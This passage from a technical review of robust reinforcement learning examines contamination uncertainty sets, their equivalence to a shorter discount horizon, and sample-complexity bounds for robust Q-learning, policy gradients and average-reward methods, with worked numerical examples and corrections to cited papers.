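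Swapping the two environments would have produced a proper test. An agent that trains in the clean task and then acts in the noisy one faces the kernel (1−ν)·clean + ν·uniform, which lies in the set whenever ε is at least ν. The experiments instead remove events that the simulator can produce, which is the kind of change that contamination sets cover worst. The design may reflect another use of the model. In their 2022 paper, Wang and Zou recommend the set for "outliers in sampling" among other things, and random jumps during training are more like those outliers than like a hazard in deployment.

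The learned values may still be valid lower bounds for the clean task, since the guarantee can hold outside the set. Let W be the average value of the next state in the clean task, measured from the lowest value in the table, and let U be the same quantity for a uniformly random state. The worst-case estimate for a transition stays at or below its clean value as long as

(1−ε)ν·U ≤ (ε + ν − εν)·W

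At ε = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, this means U can be up to 3.5 times W, and at ε = ν = 0.1, about 2.1 times. The condition is most likely to fail far from the goal, where the agent's own moves lead to low-value cells and a random jump would help it. When the condition fails, the simulator contains an opportunity that the real task lacks, like the charging station that had closed.

The step sizes don't fit the theory either. The limit theorem requires them to shrink, but they are constant. The finite-time theorem allows a constant α only if α·log(SAT/δ) is below 1, where T is the number of steps and 6δ is the permitted probability of failure. With α = 0.8, SAT/δ would have to be below 3.5, but FrozenLake has 64 state-action pairs, so SAT/δ exceeds 64 even when T = 1. The other step sizes are also too large for any training run of realistic length. If the targets for an entry were independent draws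 from a fixed distribution, the entry's variance would approach α/(2−α) times theirs and stay there, which is two thirds for α = 0.8. The FrozenLake curves therefore compare two tables that keep fluctuating, and they provide little evidence about the policies that the theorems describe.

The worst-case guarantee does not explain the higher rewards observed on these tasks. One possible explanation is that the contamination penalty effectively shortens the horizon.

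Wang and Zou also test the version with features on FrozenLake, with the same noisy training, five random features per state and γ = 0.9. They measure the squared gradient of J in the clean task over 30 runs. It approaches zero much faster with robust TDC than with ordinary TDC, which may diverge at ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. If J is the robust error measure, as the paper defines it, ordinary TDC isn't designed to reduce it, so some of this gap is expected. A small gradient also doesn't mean that the estimated values are accurate.

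### The worst-case taxi test

The comparison with RARL on the taxi task fits the contamination model much better. In the test environment, the agent moves with probability ν to the state with the lowest value in the current table, and otherwise follows the normal rules. This is the contamination adversary's strategy. In all three settings ν is at most ε, so the test kernel lies in the contamination set around the normal task. This assumes that the robust learner trained in the normal task, which Wang and Zou don't specify. Early in training, when the table is still inaccurate, the state with the lowest value may not be the worst one, so the test can be milder than the true worst case.

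In the RARL version, a second agent chooses the state to which the taxi jumps with probability ε. Robust Q-learning gets more reward than RARL and varies less between runs. This is plausible because RARL must learn by trial and error what the robust update computes with a formula. Taxi has 500 states, so an adversary that can send the taxi from any state to any other must learn about 250,000 combinations, while the robust learner's table has 3,000 entries.

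This test compares robust Q-learning only with RARL. It omits ordinary Q-learning, the baseline in the other three experiments, so the one experiment that fits the theory can't show whether the robust update gets more reward in the worst case than leaving ε at zero.

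## 2022 to 2024: Policy gradients and the equivalence with a shorter horizon

A robot that sees through a camera has too many states for a table of Q-values, and Wang and Zou's version with features can evaluate a policy but not improve it. In their 2022 paper, they improve the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and each update moves θ in the direction that raises the robust value fastest.

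### The gradient of a worst case

In an ordinary problem, the direction of fastest improvement is

1/(1−γ) · Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and d(s) is the share of discounted time the agent spends in s. The update makes actions with high Q-values more likely, especially in states the agent visits early and often.

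For the contamination model, write γ′ for γ(1−ε). Let G(start) be the same expression with γ′ in place of γ, robust Q-values in place of ordinary ones, and d(s) counted from the given start. In terms of rewards, Wang and Zou's result is

robust gradient = G(usual start) + γε/(1−γ) · G(worst state)

The first part covers the time before the adversary intervenes. The probability that it has not yet intervened falls with every step. The second part covers the time after the adversary sends the agent to the state with the lowest value. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the second part has a weight of 1.9, so nearly two thirds of the total weight falls on runs that start in that state.

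Wang and Zou prove that their formula gives the true gradient for almost every θ. Exceptions can occur where a different state becomes the worst. The formula gives a subgradient there, which is a generalised slope for functions with kinks.

### From small improvements to the best policy

The robust value isn't a bowl-shaped function of the policy, so a gradient method might stop at a policy that no small change improves but that is far from the best. Wang and Zou rule this out when θ is simply a table of action probabilities. They show that the gap to the best policy is at most

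1/((1−γ)μ_min) × the largest first-order improvement still available

where μ_min now stands for the smallest probability with which a training run starts in any given state. If no first-order improvement remains, the gap is zero. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the method therefore converges to a globally optimal policy with probability 1. The bound is loose in large problems. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.95, the factor in front is at least 20,000. For a neural network, Wang and Zou give the gradient but no guarantee of global optimality.

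To find a convergence rate, they replace the minimum with the soft minimum from their 2021 paper. A more accurate result requires a soft minimum closer to the true minimum, and therefore smaller steps. The method needs on the order of 1/η³ steps to reach accuracy η, compared with 1/η² for the ordinary policy gradient. When ε = 0, no smoothing is needed and the bound is also 1/η².

These results assume the learner knows the gradient exactly. When only simulator samples are available, Wang and Zou use an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates robust Q-values and an actor uses them to update the policy. The critic learns from single transitions, much as the 2021 Q-learning rule does. To estimate the two parts of the gradient, the actor draws a random run length that averages about 1/(1−γ′) steps. It runs the policy for that long from the usual start and again from the worst state,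 and records where each run ends. The simulator must therefore be able to start in any state the critic rates as worst, which Q-learning didn't require.

The sample bound is of order 1/η⁷, because the method makes about 1/η³ policy updates and the critic needs about 1/η⁴ samples for each. Halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by 128 and the bound for robust Q-learning by about four.

### Experiments in which robustness may not matter

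Wang and Zou compare their robust method with the ordinary policy gradient on the taxi task and on two Garnet problems, which have randomly generated transition kernels. One has 12 states and 6 actions, and the other has 20 states and 10 actions. The two methods perform the same at ε = 0. They report that the robust method finds policies with much better worst-case values when ε is above 0.

The Garnet results are hard to interpret because of the rewards. The agent receives 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in any other state, and nothing otherwise. A policy that always takes the rewarded action earns 1 at every step under any transition kernel. No policy can do better, so this one is optimal for both the ordinary and the robust problem at every ε. If the ordinary method scores lower, the reason must be that it hasn't yet found an optimal policy or that the evaluation is inaccurate,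 rather than a conflict between ordinary and robust performance.

In another test, the soft minimum performs poorly at a sharpness of 1, but its performance approaches that of the exact method as sharpness increases. Wang and Zou also train small neural networks on a Garnet problem with 30 states and 20 actions, where the robust actor-critic beats the ordinary one in the worst case. The reward rule has the same flaw there. On the taxi task, the robust actor-critic earns much more than RARL, whose adversary again has to learn where to send the taxi.

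### The same policy from a shorter discount

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, developed a competing method for more general uncertainty sets. It alternates between searching for a nearly worst-case kernel and taking a gradient step against it, and the search must become more precise as training goes on. In an appendix, they prove that the optimal robust policy under the contamination model is the ordinary optimal policy for the simulator with the discount factor γ′ = γ(1−ε), so this model doesn't need a special method.

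The proof is short. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1−ε) Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) ] + γε·min V

The adversary's term, γε·min V, is the same for every action in every state. Without it, this would be the ordinary Bellman equation with discount γ′. Let v be the solution of that ordinary equation, and try V = v + c, with the same constant c for every state. Adding c to all values raises the maximum by γ(1−ε)c and the adversary's term by γεc, which makes γc in total. So V = v + c solves the robust equation if

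c = γc + γε·min v

which gives

robust value = v + γε·min v/(1−γ)

The robust equation has only one solution, so this is it. Adding a constant to every state doesn't change which action is best.

In the three-state task with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, γ′ is 0.72. The ordinary values at that discount are 1.35 for Start, 1.97 for Good and 0.97 for Bad. The constant is 0.18 × 0.97/0.1 ≈ 1.74. Adding it to each value gives 3.09, 3.71 and 2.71, which are the robust values found earlier.

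Wang and colleagues prove the result by applying the robust operator repeatedly and summing the adversary's contributions, which form a geometric series. The last lines of their printed proof omit a factor of γε from the sum. In terms of rewards, the printed formula would give Start a value of about 11 in the three-state task, although no policy can earn more than 10 at γ = 0.9. The error changes only the size of the constant, so the proposition still holds.

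The equivalence simplifies the robust gradient. Robust Q-values differ from the ordinary ones at γ′ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient because the action probabilities in each state always sum to 1. G is therefore the ordinary policy gradient at discount γ′, and the robust method amounts to running it with extra starts in the worst state. The smoothing is unnecessary when the policy is a table, because an engineer can run the ordinary policy gradient at γ′, with its bound of order 1/η², and compute the robust values afterwards. If every value at γ′ is within δ of its optimum, every robust value is within δ(1−γ′)/(1−γ) of its own, or 2.9δ for γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1.

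However, the extra starts can matter when the class of policies is limited. A small neural network, for example, may be unable to act well in every state, and the extra starts then affect how it trades off performance between states.

### An impatient planner

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.5 after three steps. Either choice leads to a final state worth 0, and no state is worth less. Under the nominal model, waiting is worth 0.95³ × 1.5 = 1.286, so the agent should wait. At ε = 0.1, the discount factor becomes 0.855 and waiting is worth 0.855³ × 1.5 = 0.938, so the robust planner takes the smaller reward. The planner switches from waiting to taking the immediate reward near ε = 0.08.

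In this example, the agent receives the larger reward only if the adversary does not intervene for three steps. The probability of that is 0.9³ = 0.729, and 0.729 × 1.286 is again 0.938. The contamination model makes the planner favor earlier rewards because the adversary may intervene before later ones arrive.

The effect is strong when the original horizon is long. For γ = 0.99:

| ε | γ′ | Effective horizon in steps |
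| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.941 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 2 |

The horizon can never exceed 1/ε, however close γ is to 1. Covering a steady simulator error often requires a large ε, and therefore a short horizon. With ε = 0.5, the horizon is at most two moves, and later rewards have little effect on the plan.

The choice stays the same if we add the unvisited state Broken from the previous section, which gives a reward of −0.5 per step forever and so is worth −10. At ε = 0.1, the robust value of taking 1 immediately falls from 1 to −5.55, and the value of waiting falls from 0.938 to −5.61, so both fall by 6.55. If Broken is worth −1,000, both fall by 655, and the choice is still the same. The adversary can send the agent to Broken with the same probability from anywhere, even from the final state, so no action makes the agent safer.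 The planner's choice therefore depends on ε but not on how bad the hazard is.

One advantage of this is that if a Q-learner has the wrong value for Broken, the error shifts all other values by the same amount, which invalidates the guarantee but doesn't change the policy.

### Limited or merely simple?

Wang and colleagues take the equivalence as evidence that the contamination model has limited applicability. They call Wang and Zou's algorithm compellingly simple, but describe the set as "very limited" compared with those their own method can handle. Wang and Zou argue in defence that this simplicity makes the gradient and its convergence analysis tractable.

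The critics are right that an engineer who chooses ε could get the same policy from standard software by choosing a smaller discount factor γ′. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a 2023 paper, describes the contamination penalty as independent of the policy. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* still motivates robust Q-learning by the failures of regular Q-learning under contamination. That comparison is fair when both methods use the original discount factor γ, but regular Q-learning with γ′ has the same optimal policy as robust Q-learning.

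The experiments in Wang and Zou's 2022 paper should therefore have included an ordinary learner with discount γ′, but the main text has no such baseline. The same baseline would also be informative for their earlier FrozenLake tests, where γ = 0.96 and ε = 0.2 give γ′ = 0.768, or a horizon of about four steps instead of 25. The robust and ordinary learners' tables can differ by more than a constant during training, so the comparison could still show whether one learns faster.

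The guarantee is still useful because the equivalence shows what a lower discount factor protects against. If the deployment discount factor is 0.99, an engineer who trains with 0.95 gets the best worst-case policy for ε ≈ 0.04. Adding the constant to the learned values gives the reward that the policy guarantees across that contamination set.

### Constraints and the fail state

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, apply the shorter horizon to problems with safety requirements or limited budgets. The agent maximises the robust value of its reward r while keeping the robust value of a second reward g, which measures something like safe driving, at or above a threshold τ. The worst case is determined separately for each value, so the two can differ.

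The equivalence doesn't automatically carry over to constrained problems. For a fixed policy, the robust value is v + γε·min v/(1−γ), where v is that policy's value at discount γ′, so min v depends on the policy. Without constraints the equivalence still holds, because the optimal policy at γ′ maximises the value of every state at once, including the lowest. A constraint usually rules out that policy, and two policies with the same v at the start may then have different minima, and so different robust values.

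Zhang and colleagues remove the problem by assuming a fail state, such as a crashed car, that the agent can never leave and where it earns neither r nor g. Since rewards can't be negative, the lowest value is then 0 for every policy and for both rewards. The correction terms vanish, and the robust value at γ equals the ordinary value at γ′, so standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning apply.

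Their algorithm is a repeated game. One player finds the best policy for a weighted combination of r and g at discount γ′, and the other adjusts the weight on g according to whether the policy meets the threshold. The final policy picks one of the policies from all rounds at random before each run and follows it throughout. (The paper states lower limits on g, but its formulas subtract g and its pseudocode increases the weight when the total exceeds τ, which enforces upper limits. The reduction to γ′ works with either sign.)

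The threshold has to stay the same when the discount shrinks. Suppose g is 1 at each step until a failure, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. A policy that never fails in the simulator has a value of 20 there but only 1/(1−0.855) ≈ 6.9 in the worst case. If the threshold is 10, the policy does not meet it. An engineer who also scaled the threshold down, to about 3.4, would wrongly accept the policy. Tests in changed environments must use the original discount, because those environments already contain the disturbances and shortening the horizon would count them twice.

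Zhang and colleagues prove that a popular type of method can't work for general uncertainty sets. These methods improve a policy by choosing the best action in each state from the combined value of the next states. In the paper's two-state example, two policies take the same action in the first state, and both have a combined value of 20 in the second state when the weight on g is 1. Their combined values in the first state still differ, at 19 and about 18.9, because the worst transitions for r and g can differ. (The printed calculation for the second policy uses an immediate reward of 0 where the example's reward table has 1, but the conclusion still holds.) The result doesn't rule out other types of method.

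### Car racing with three discounts

Zhang and colleagues test their algorithm on a simulated racing car. The agent receives raw images of the track and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. It gets a reward of about 3.6 for each of the 281 track tiles it passes and loses 0.1 per time step. One constraint reward counts braking actions and has a threshold of 2. The other measures the car's distance from the centre of the lane and has a threshold of 4.

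The baseline trains with a discount of 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 steps. One robust version uses 0.925 (ε ≈ 0.026, about 13 steps) and the other uses 0.90 (ε ≈ 0.053, 10 steps). The tests change the car's power, inertia, braking strength or steering angle, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The policies with shorter horizons satisfy the constraints under more of these changes. They sometimes also earn more of the main reward when the steering changes.

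The experiment shows that a shorter horizon can help, but contamination isn't the only possible reason. The tested changes affect every step, so the ε needed to cover them could be far above 0.053. A shorter horizon also makes learning from a fixed dataset easier. Zhang and colleagues' error bound for the main reward contains a factor 1/(1−γ′)³, which shrinks eightfold when γ′ falls from 0.95 to 0.90. They also chose thresholds close to the baseline's own results, so that the baseline met the braking constraint and violated the other one. Small differences between policies can therefore decide whether they pass.

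The loss of 0.1 per step also violates the theory's assumption that rewards aren't negative, so the fail state may not have the lowest value. This matters little here because, at a discount of 0.90, the neglected term changes the robust value by at most 1, less than a third of the reward for one tile.

### When the equivalence fails

The derivation relies on the adversary's term being the same for every action and every state. If ε depends on both, the term inside the maximum becomes

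r(s,a) + γ(1−ε(s,a))·E_p[V] + γ·ε(s,a)·min V

and the planner has a reason to avoid unreliable transitions. Return to the choice between 1 now and 1.5 later, and suppose that contamination affects only the three waiting steps. Collecting a reward is safe, and so is the final state. If Broken is worth −10, the planner stops waiting once ε exceeds about 0.009, instead of 0.08. If Broken is worth −100, the limit is about 0.001. The severity of the hazard now matters because the agent can do something about it.

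*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar result for sets that let each transition distribution move within a ball. The adversary's effect is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the immediate reward. The penalty is the product of γ, the ball's radius for that state and action, and a measure of how much values vary across states. If the radii are equal, every action has the same penalty, as with Roy and colleagues' equal balls. If they differ, actions with less certain transition probabilities have larger penalties, which discourages the agent from choosing them.

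The equivalence also fails when the adversary can send the agent only to certain states. Kumar and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for an uncertainty set to include impossible transitions, such as a jump across several cells of a grid. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to contamination, using an "adjacent" set in which the adversary can choose only among neighbouring states.

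Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 in two steps along a ledge or in three steps through a corridor. It can fall into a state worth 0 from the ledge but not from the corridor. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the ledge is worth 0.731 and the corridor 0.625 under the ordinary contamination model, because the adversary can make the robot fall from anywhere. If the adversary can move the robot only to neighbouring states, the ledge is worth 0.812 and the corridor 0.853, so the robot takes the longer, safer route. An ordinary planner prefers the two-step route at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so shortening its horizon could not produce this choice.

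Another possibility is to link the adversary's choices across actions. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls it unclear how to extend the contamination set to s-rectangular uncertainty. One option is to give the adversary a fixed total amount of contamination for each state, which it divides among the actions before the agent moves. The adversary would put the most on actions that the agent is likely to take and where it has much to lose, so the agent could gain by randomising, which an ordinary planner with a lower discount factor never needs to do.

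## 2022 to 2026: What other uncertainty sets and average reward cost to learn

The robot with worn wheels, which lands one centimetre short of every predicted position, needs ε = 1 under the contamination model. A Wasserstein set covers the same error with a radius of one centimetre, because it limits the average distance probability has to move between states to turn the simulator's distribution into the real one. A chi-square set limits Σ (q(s′) − p(s′))²/p(s′), so the adversary can only change the frequencies of outcomes the simulator already produces. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, choose it for cases such as an actuator fault that the simulator includes with the wrong frequency.

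These sets can change the policy in ways a shorter horizon can't. They are also harder to learn from samples, because their worst-case expectation isn't linear in p.

### A bias towards optimism

Action B leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0. Its worst-case value is 8 under a contamination set of level 0.2, a total variation set of level 0.1 or a chi-square set of radius 0.04. Suppose the learner draws n next states, uses the observed frequencies as its estimate of p, and computes the worst case around that estimate. On average it gets:

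| Next states drawn | Contamination | Total variation | Chi-square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.13 | 8.38 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.01 | 8.14 |
| correct value | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If p is the probability of the good state, the chi-square value is 20 × [p − 0.2√(p(1−p))], or 0 if that is negative. The square root is largest at p = 1/2 and smaller at an estimate of 1/4 or 3/4, so errors in either direction weaken the adversary and don't cancel. The resulting bias is about 1/n for large n. A Kullback–Leibler set of radius 0.02 gives almost the same column. If the two states are one unit apart, the simplest Wasserstein set of radius 0.1 is the same as the total variation set.

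*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) lists formulas for all these worst cases. Each is a maximum over auxiliary numbers of an expression that is linear in p or curves upwards, so the worst case is a convex function of p. The average of a convex function over noisy estimates of p is never below its value at the true p. Any bias therefore makes the worst case look better than it is, and a guarantee based on it may be too optimistic.

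### Correcting the bias with a few large samples

Drawing thousands of next states for every update would make the bias small, but multilevel Monte Carlo removes it with fewer samples. In the chi-square column, the average starts at 10 and falls by 1, then by 0.62, then by 0.24, and so on. The correct value is 10 plus the infinite sum of these changes. The method estimates that sum by picking one change at random and giving it extra weight.

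The learner first draws a number N, which equals n with probability Ψ(1−Ψ)ⁿ for some Ψ between 0 and 1. It then draws 2^(N+1) next states from the same state and action, and computes

estimate = W(first) + [ W(all) − (W(odd) + W(even))/2 ] / P(N)

where W is the worst-case value around the observed frequencies, P(N) is the probability of the chosen N, and "odd" and "even" are the two halves of the sample. On average, the bracket equals the change from 2^N next states to 2^(N+1). Dividing by P(N) compensates for how rarely the learner picks that change, so the average over all N is the whole sum. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and has bounded variance for total variation, chi-square, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein sets.

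A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose Ψ = 1/2, N = 0, and the two sampled next states are worth 0 and 20, in that order. Under the chi-square set, the two samples together give 8, while the halves average 10. The bracket is therefore 8 − 10 = −2, and the estimate is 0 + (−2)/(1/2) = −4, although no state is worth less than 0.

The expected number of samples is a more serious problem. With Ψ = 1/2, the learner needs 2^(n+1) next states with probability 1/2^(n+1), so each n adds one to the expected number, and the total is infinite. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, identify this flaw in earlier multilevel estimators. A larger Ψ makes large samples rarer, but it also divides their corrections by smaller probabilities, which can make the variance infinite. Any Ψ between 1/2 and 3/4 keeps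 both the expected number of samples and the variance finite where the worst case is a smooth function of p, but no Ψ does so at a kink. Action B's total variation value, 20 × max(p − 0.1, 0), has a kink at p = 0.1, and a learner who doesn't know p can't rule out that value.

Xu and colleagues solve this by capping N at some level M. With Ψ = 1/2, the learner draws M + 2 next states on average, and the estimate has exactly the same bias as a plain calculation with 2^(M+1) next states. At M = 9, the learner draws an average of 11 next states and gets the bias of a plain calculation with 1,024, which is about 0.001 in the chi-square example. The bias shrinks exponentially as M grows.

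Multilevel methods need a simulator that can sample repeatedly from the same state. Even with the level capped at M = 9, one estimate in 512 on average takes 1,024 draws. Robust Q-learning under contamination needs only one next state per update, so it can learn from a single trajectory.

### A chi-square target from a single path

Mandal and colleagues avoid repeated draws by rewriting the chi-square worst case, which equals

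max over b of [ b − √(1+δ) · √Z(b) ], with Z(b) = E_p[ max(b − V(s′), 0)² ]

where δ is the radius. One observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of Z(b), but not of its square root. They remove the root with the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of [ z/(2u) + u/2 ]

For action B the best b is 60, which makes Z equal to 2,600 and the best u about 51. For any fixed b and u, the expression is linear in Z, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate. The learner improves b and u gradually for each state and action, representing them with features as it does the Q-values. The updates divide by u, so u must not fall below a floor ℓ. The floor lowers the estimated worst case by at most √(1+δ)·ℓ/2.

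The algorithm keeps its target values fixed over long blocks of steps. The proof can then use the fact that the exact robust Bellman operator is a contraction, without requiring the same of its feature-based approximation, so the guarantee holds for every discount factor γ below 1. The corresponding results of Roy and colleagues and of Panaganti and Kalathil needed much smaller discount factors.

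For a permitted error of η, the required path length is of order 1/η⁶, if the features can represent the necessary functions to that accuracy. Halving the permitted error multiplies the path length by 64, compared with a factor of 4 for Wang and Zou's tabular method under contamination. These are upper bounds for different settings, and part of the difference comes from the features.

### Sample counts with a generative model

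A fairer comparison gives every method the same access to data. Researchers usually assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action. As in Panaganti and Kalathil's method, the learner estimates the kernel once by counting sampled transitions, then plans against the uncertainty set around that estimate. The bias remains, but it shrinks as the sample grows, so the method needs no multilevel correction.

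For total variation sets, Shi, Li and colleagues, in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved in 2023 that the necessary number of samples is of order

SA/((1−γ)²η²) · min{ 1/(1−γ), 1/δ }

leaving out logarithms, where δ is the level of the set. They also proved a matching lower bound. The count is never larger than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, SA/((1−γ)³η²), and it falls as δ rises above 1−γ. The best earlier upper bound in their comparison, by Panaganti and Kalathil, grows with S² instead of S. For 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is a million times smaller.

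The robust planning problem is harder but needs fewer samples, partly because the adversary makes the values of different states more similar. A total variation adversary of level δ can always send the agent to the worst state with probability δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Bellman equation then implies that the robust values of two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ(1−δ)). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 9.2, compared with 100 without the adversary. When the next states have similar values, an error in the estimated kernel changes the estimated value less.

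A Kullback–Leibler adversary can't do this, because it can't send the agent to a state that has probability zero in the simulator. If a state does occur there but only rarely, the learner has to estimate that small probability. The sample count therefore also depends on p_min, the smallest transition probability in the simulator that isn't zero. For a radius δ below 1, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* gives an upper bound of SA/((1−γ)³η²) times

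1 + min{ e^(δ/p_min), √δ/p_min, 1/p_min } + √δ/(1−γ)

For a very small radius, this reduces to the ordinary sample count. At a radius of log(1/p_min) or more, the adversary can put all the probability on any next state that the simulator can produce, so the exact probabilities no longer matter. The learner only has to find out which transitions are possible, which takes about SA/p_min samples regardless of the discount factor and the required accuracy.

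### A much smaller count for contamination

The same paper lists an upper bound of SA/((1−γ)⁵η²) for contamination sets. This is larger than its bounds for most other sets, even though contamination has the simplest worst case. A short derivation from the reduced-discount equivalence gives a much smaller upper bound.

An ordinary learner at discount γ′ = γ(1−ε) needs SA/((1−γ′)³η′²) samples to find a policy whose value at γ′ is within η′ of the best. The loss in robust value is then at most η′(1−γ′)/(1−γ). To keep that loss below η, the learner can choose

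η′ = η(1−γ)/(1−γ′)

Substituting this into the ordinary count gives

SA/((1−γ′)(1−γ)²η²)

again without constants and logarithms. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary count. Since 1−γ′ = (1−γ) + γε, it has essentially the same form as the count for total variation, with ε in place of δ. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, γ′ is 0.891 and the factor in front of SA/η² is about 9 × 10⁴, compared with 10¹⁰ for the listed bound.

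The table below gives this factor for several uncertainty sets at γ = 0.99. The Kullback–Leibler row assumes p_min = 0.01, and the chi-square figures come from bounds cited in the Kullback–Leibler paper.

| Set | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none (ordinary learning) | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| total variation, 0.1 | 10⁵ | 10⁵ |
| chi-square, 0.04 | 5 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Kullback–Leibler, 0.02 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁷ |
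| contamination, listed bound | – | 10¹⁰ |
| contamination, 0.1, by the derivation | – | 9 × 10⁴ |

This table omits constants, so small differences between the bounds are meaningless, but a factor of 100,000 is still meaningful. Each upper bound comes from one proof about one algorithm and can be far above the number of samples the problem requires. Early bounds for Kullback–Leibler sets contained a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99, which later proofs removed. The listed exponents therefore don't show that contamination sets require the most samples to learn.

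The derivation assumes that the learner can query any state and action, so it doesn't directly improve Wang and Zou's bound for a single path. However, the same substitution works for ordinary Q-learning at γ′ on a single path.

### Average reward without a discount factor

Discounting is awkward for a warehouse or a communication network that runs for years. The engineer usually wants the highest average reward per step in the long run, with next year's rewards counting as much as today's. The robust version of the Bellman equation becomes

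V(s) + g = max over a of [ r(s,a) + worst-case E[V] ]

where g is the best average reward that the agent can guarantee, and V(s) measures the advantage of starting in s. Only differences between the values matter, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the equation true.

Wang and colleagues adapt Q-learning to this equation. Their method updates every entry of the table with a sampled worst case and subtracts an offset, such as the average of all entries, to stop the values from drifting. They prove that the offset converges to g with probability 1 for contamination sets and the four other types. The proof assumes that under every policy and every kernel in the set, the agent ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. It gives no rate of convergence, so it can't tell an engineer how long to train. (For contamination, the printed sampling formula also contains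 a stray γ, which doesn't belong in a problem without discounting.)

In one experiment, a robot collects cans and finds one with probability 0.5 when it searches. If it finds nothing, its battery runs out and somebody has to carry it back. When its battery is low, the robot searches if trained with ordinary Q-learning, but waits for someone to bring a can if trained with robust learning at a level of 0.4. The ordinary policy earns more when the real chance of success is close to 0.5, and the robust policy earns more when that chance can be much lower.

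But the level of 0.4 means something different for each set. If the search has two outcomes, a contamination set of that level includes chances of success down to 0.3, a chi-square set down to 0.18 and a total variation set down to 0.1. Comparing different sets at the same level therefore compares different amounts of protection.

### The average reward under contamination

For contamination, the average-reward problem also reduces to an ordinary discounted one. The equation is

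V(s) + g = max over a of [ r(s,a) + (1−ε)·E_p[V] ] + ε·min V

Let v be the optimal value function of the simulator at discount 1−ε, so that v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + (1−ε)·E_p[v] ]. Trying V = v turns the right-hand side into v(s) + ε·min v. The equation therefore holds with

g = ε·min v

The best guaranteed average reward is ε times the optimal value of the worst state at discount 1−ε. The policy that is optimal at that discount achieves it.

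At each step, the adversary sends the agent to the worst state with probability ε, which divides the agent's trajectory into runs of 1/ε steps on average. The expected reward of a run is min v, because the run continues for another step with probability 1−ε. Dividing this reward by the average run length gives the formula's ε·min v.

In the three-state task with ε = 0.2, the discount is 0.8. The values for always going left are 2 for Start, 2.6 for Good and 1.6 for Bad, so g = 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. Without contamination, the agent is in Good on 45% of its steps and earns 0.45 per step. Under the worst kernel, it is in Good on 32% of its steps and earns 0.32 per step, which matches the formula.

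The horizon limit of 1/ε steps still applies when an engineer chooses average reward to avoid short-sighted policies. With ε = 0.1, the effective planning horizon is ten steps, even for a warehouse that operates for years.

The formula also gives a sample count. An error of η in g corresponds to an error of η/ε in v, and putting that accuracy into the ordinary count at discount 1−ε gives

SA/(ε³(η/ε)²) = SA/(εη²)

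For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is 100,000 next states for each state and action, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The derivation needs no assumption about how the agent moves through the states, because it uses only the two Bellman equations and the ordinary discounted result.

### Errors that don't matter

Other sets have no such shortcut, so researchers had to analyse the average-reward equation directly. Without a discount factor, the usual contraction argument fails, because values that are all 1 too high before an update are still 1 too high afterwards. A constant error doesn't affect the policy, so the solution is to measure errors with a semi-norm, a measure of size that ignores constants.

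The most natural choice is the span, the largest error minus the smallest. Xu and colleagues use it to analyse evaluating a fixed policy. They state that each update shrinks the span by a fixed factor if, under every kernel in the set, the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't return to states on a fixed cycle. From this they derive the first finite-sample bound of order 1/η² for the problem.

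The lemma behind this contraction is too strong. Suppose a chain has three states, where state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 either leads to state 1 or stays put, with equal probability. This chain meets the lemma's conditions. If the errors in the three states are 0.5, 1 and 0, they become 1, 0 and 0.25 after one update, so the span is still 1. After another update they are 0, 0.25 and 0.625, and the span falls to 0.625. The update shrinks the span over several steps, but not necessarily in each one.

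*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the analysis from evaluating a policy to finding the best one, and it builds a different semi-norm by looking further ahead. Apart from constants, its size for an error x is the largest value of

α^(−k) × (size of x after k more steps)

over all k and all sequences of k kernels and policies, for some α below 1. After one update, every possible future of the error is one step shorter, so its size by this measure has shrunk by a factor of at least α. This works if errors die out faster than αᵏ under every sequence, which the paper derives from the same conditions on the agent's movement, now for every policy as well as every kernel.

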